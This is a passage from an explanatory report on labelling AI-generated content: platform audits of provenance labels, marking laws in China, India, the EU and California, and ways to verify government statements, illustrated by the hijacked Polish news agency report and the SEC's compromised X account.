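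According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, part of the problem was that Meta AI recorded the AI origin of its images in a different metadata field, one of IPTC's own. Instagram recognised some of those images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube evidently did not check that field.

The audits measured labels, so they don't show how often the underlying data was lost. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who works on the C2PA standard, told Indicator that many platforms read the records but sometimes use them only internally. The difference hardly matters to an ordinary viewer, but an investigator might still recover a record by asking the platform for the original file.

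Indicator also did not try to deceive anyone and used well-known tools from companies that had promised to mark their output, so the platforms would presumably do worse with a forger's content. Both audits took place before the EU's marking rules began to apply in August 2026, and labelling may have improved since.

The audits also suggest that a government would gain little from signing its videos until platforms display the signatures more reliably. If a ministry signed every video it released and a platform showed the signature on 67 percent of them, a third of the genuine videos would appear unsigned, as would all the forgeries. A missing signature would then multiply the odds of forgery by only about three. If the platform showed the signature on 95 percent of genuine videos, a missing one would multiply the odds by 20.

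### Laws that require marks

Indicator's first audit tested voluntary promises. Several governments now require marks, on different dates and for different kinds of content.

| Place | Start date | Does it cover text? | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1 September 2025 | Yes | Visible labels and hidden marks in metadata; platforms must check for them |
| India | 20 February 2026 | No, only sound and pictures | Labels and, where feasible, permanent metadata; large platforms must ask uploaders and check their answers |
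| European Union | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for marks from systems already on the market | Yes | Machine-readable marks by providers; visible labels by professional users in some cases |
| California | 2 August 2026, postponed from 1 January | No, only images, video and audio | Hidden marks, an optional visible label and a free detection tool |

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable way. Organisations and professionals who use AI must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave older systems a later deadline. Jarovsky notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) that this grace period ended on 2 December, and that fines can reach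 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

The Act does not prescribe a technique. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes a voluntary code that gives companies one accepted way to comply. According to the law firm Orrick's guide, *EU AI Act* (2026), signatories must generally combine signed, time-stamped metadata with a hidden watermark. The combination makes sense because a watermark survives more copying than metadata, which is easily lost but can carry more information, such as the tool and the time.

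The exemptions from the labelling duty matter for impersonation. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the duty does not cover people who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and share them on social media, though the company whose tool they use must still mark the output. Text also needs no visible label if a person with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance, or if it was under real editorial control. A ministry that drafts a statement with Claude and has a knowledgeable official review it can lawfully publish it unlabelled. The text may still carry a watermark, and a journalist who finds it might wrongly accuse the ministry of hiding something.

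China's measures give more of the work to platforms, which must check an uploaded file's metadata for the hidden mark and tell viewers that the item is AI-generated, or possibly or suspectedly so if the evidence is weaker. The measures forbid people to delete, alter or fake the marks. But a user can ask a provider for content without a visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must then keep a record of the request for at least six months.

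India's rules come closest to addressing forged state papers. Services that generate content must take technical steps to stop users from creating false documents or deceptive depictions of real people. Platforms also have three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after an order from a court or the government, but no order is issued until someone notices the fake. The short deadline also lets officials quickly remove a genuine recording that embarrasses them, if they can call it a deepfake.

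California's AI Transparency Act applies to providers with more than a million monthly users. The amendment that postponed it also gave large platforms until January 2027 to start showing users the provenance data the platforms find, and camera makers until 2028 to offer signing. Those duties more directly address the failures that Indicator measured than the marking rules do.

All these laws mainly constrain companies and people who intend to obey them. A state agency that forges another government's documents can ignore the laws and run its own model. The laws make it more likely that a careless forger will leave a mark, as may have happened with the Homeland Security memo. But a missing mark doesn't show that an item is genuine, because the output of non-compliant tools is unmarked, as are real photographs and human writing.

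### Official channels

Readers can often check whether a government published an item without knowing how it was made. The simplest check is the web address. The American ending .gov and the British .gov.uk are reserved for public bodies, so a forger can copy a ministry's layout but can't easily register a matching address. Only the end of the domain name counts, so "gov" in the middle doesn't show that a site is official. The check is harder in countries without a reserved ending. German ministries, for example, have long used ordinary .de addresses, the kind anyone can register.

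Email has a similar check that runs automatically. Many organisations' mail servers sign each outgoing message with a private key, and the receiving server looks up the public key in the sender's domain records. A valid signature shows that the message came through the domain's own system and that nobody altered the signed parts on the way. It doesn't show that the named official wrote the message, since one sent by an intruder from the official's account gets the same signature. The check also doesn't help a recipient who doesn't notice that a message comes from the wrong domain, or an official who agrees to move the conversation to a private messaging app.

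Published records are the best check for anything a government has to publish. A reader who doubts that the EU amended its AI Act can look up Regulation 2026/1744 in the Official Journal, whose electronic edition carries an electronic signature. If a forger invents a regulation and gives it a number, the Journal will have either nothing under that number or a different text. Records are weaker evidence for what governments publish only by custom, such as the summaries of British prime ministers' calls.

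For a private message, the most useful check is to contact the supposed sender using a phone number or address the recipient already had, as the FBI advises. For example, if a message says a minister wants a call, the recipient can ring the ministry's switchboard, where staff can quickly confirm whether the minister asked for one.

Confirmation can be slow when the item is already public, as it was with the Macron-Burnham transcript. A press office can hardly deny a call before checking with the supposed participants, and it may worry that a denial will draw attention to the fake. If a ministry regularly posts every statement on its own site within minutes, a journalist can see that a suspect statement is missing without waiting for the press office to reply.

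### Leaks and hijacked channels

Official channels are little help in checking a supposed leak, such as the Macron-Burnham transcript. Nobody expects a government to sign or confirm a record of a secret conversation, so the lack of a signature or confirmation is hardly evidence of forgery.

Leaked emails are a partial exception, because the mail server's signature can stay with a message after someone steals it. In 2016 WikiLeaks published emails from the account of John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, and outside experts used these signatures to confirm that many of them were unaltered. The method needs the complete original message, so it can't verify a screenshot or a retyped copy, and telephone calls leave no comparable signature.

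An attacker can also take over a genuine channel. On 31 May 2024, the Polish Press Agency (PAP), Poland's state news agency, sent its subscribers a false report that Prime Minister Donald Tusk had announced a partial mobilisation, with 200,000 people to be called up from 1 July and sent to Ukraine. PAP withdrew the report, then had to withdraw it again when it reappeared about 20 minutes later. The agency said that its staff had neither written nor sent it. Tusk blamed a cyberattack and pointed to Russia. Poles were due to vote in the European Parliament election nine days later.

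Subscribers had good reason to trust the report because it came through PAP's real news service. Checking the web address would not have exposed it, and neither would checking for a digital signature if PAP's system automatically signed everything it sent. A detector of machine-written text could not have determined whether PAP had issued the report.

A second source exposed the forgery when government officials quickly denied that there was any mobilisation. The agency also disowned the text. Editors could also have checked the story against the legal procedure. Under Poland's constitution the president orders a mobilisation at the prime minister's request, so a real one would have involved the president's office as well. To make the story consistent, an attacker would have had to break into several institutions at once and prevent all of them from denying it by telephone.

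The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, had a similar experience that January. An intruder who had taken control of the phone number linked to its X account used the account to announce that the commission had approved a new kind of Bitcoin fund, and the price of Bitcoin jumped. About 15 minutes later the commission's chairman, Gary Gensler, wrote from his own account that the announcement was unauthorised. The commission did approve the funds the next day, so traders who had judged the post by its plausibility were right about the decision but had still mistaken an intruder's post for the commission's.
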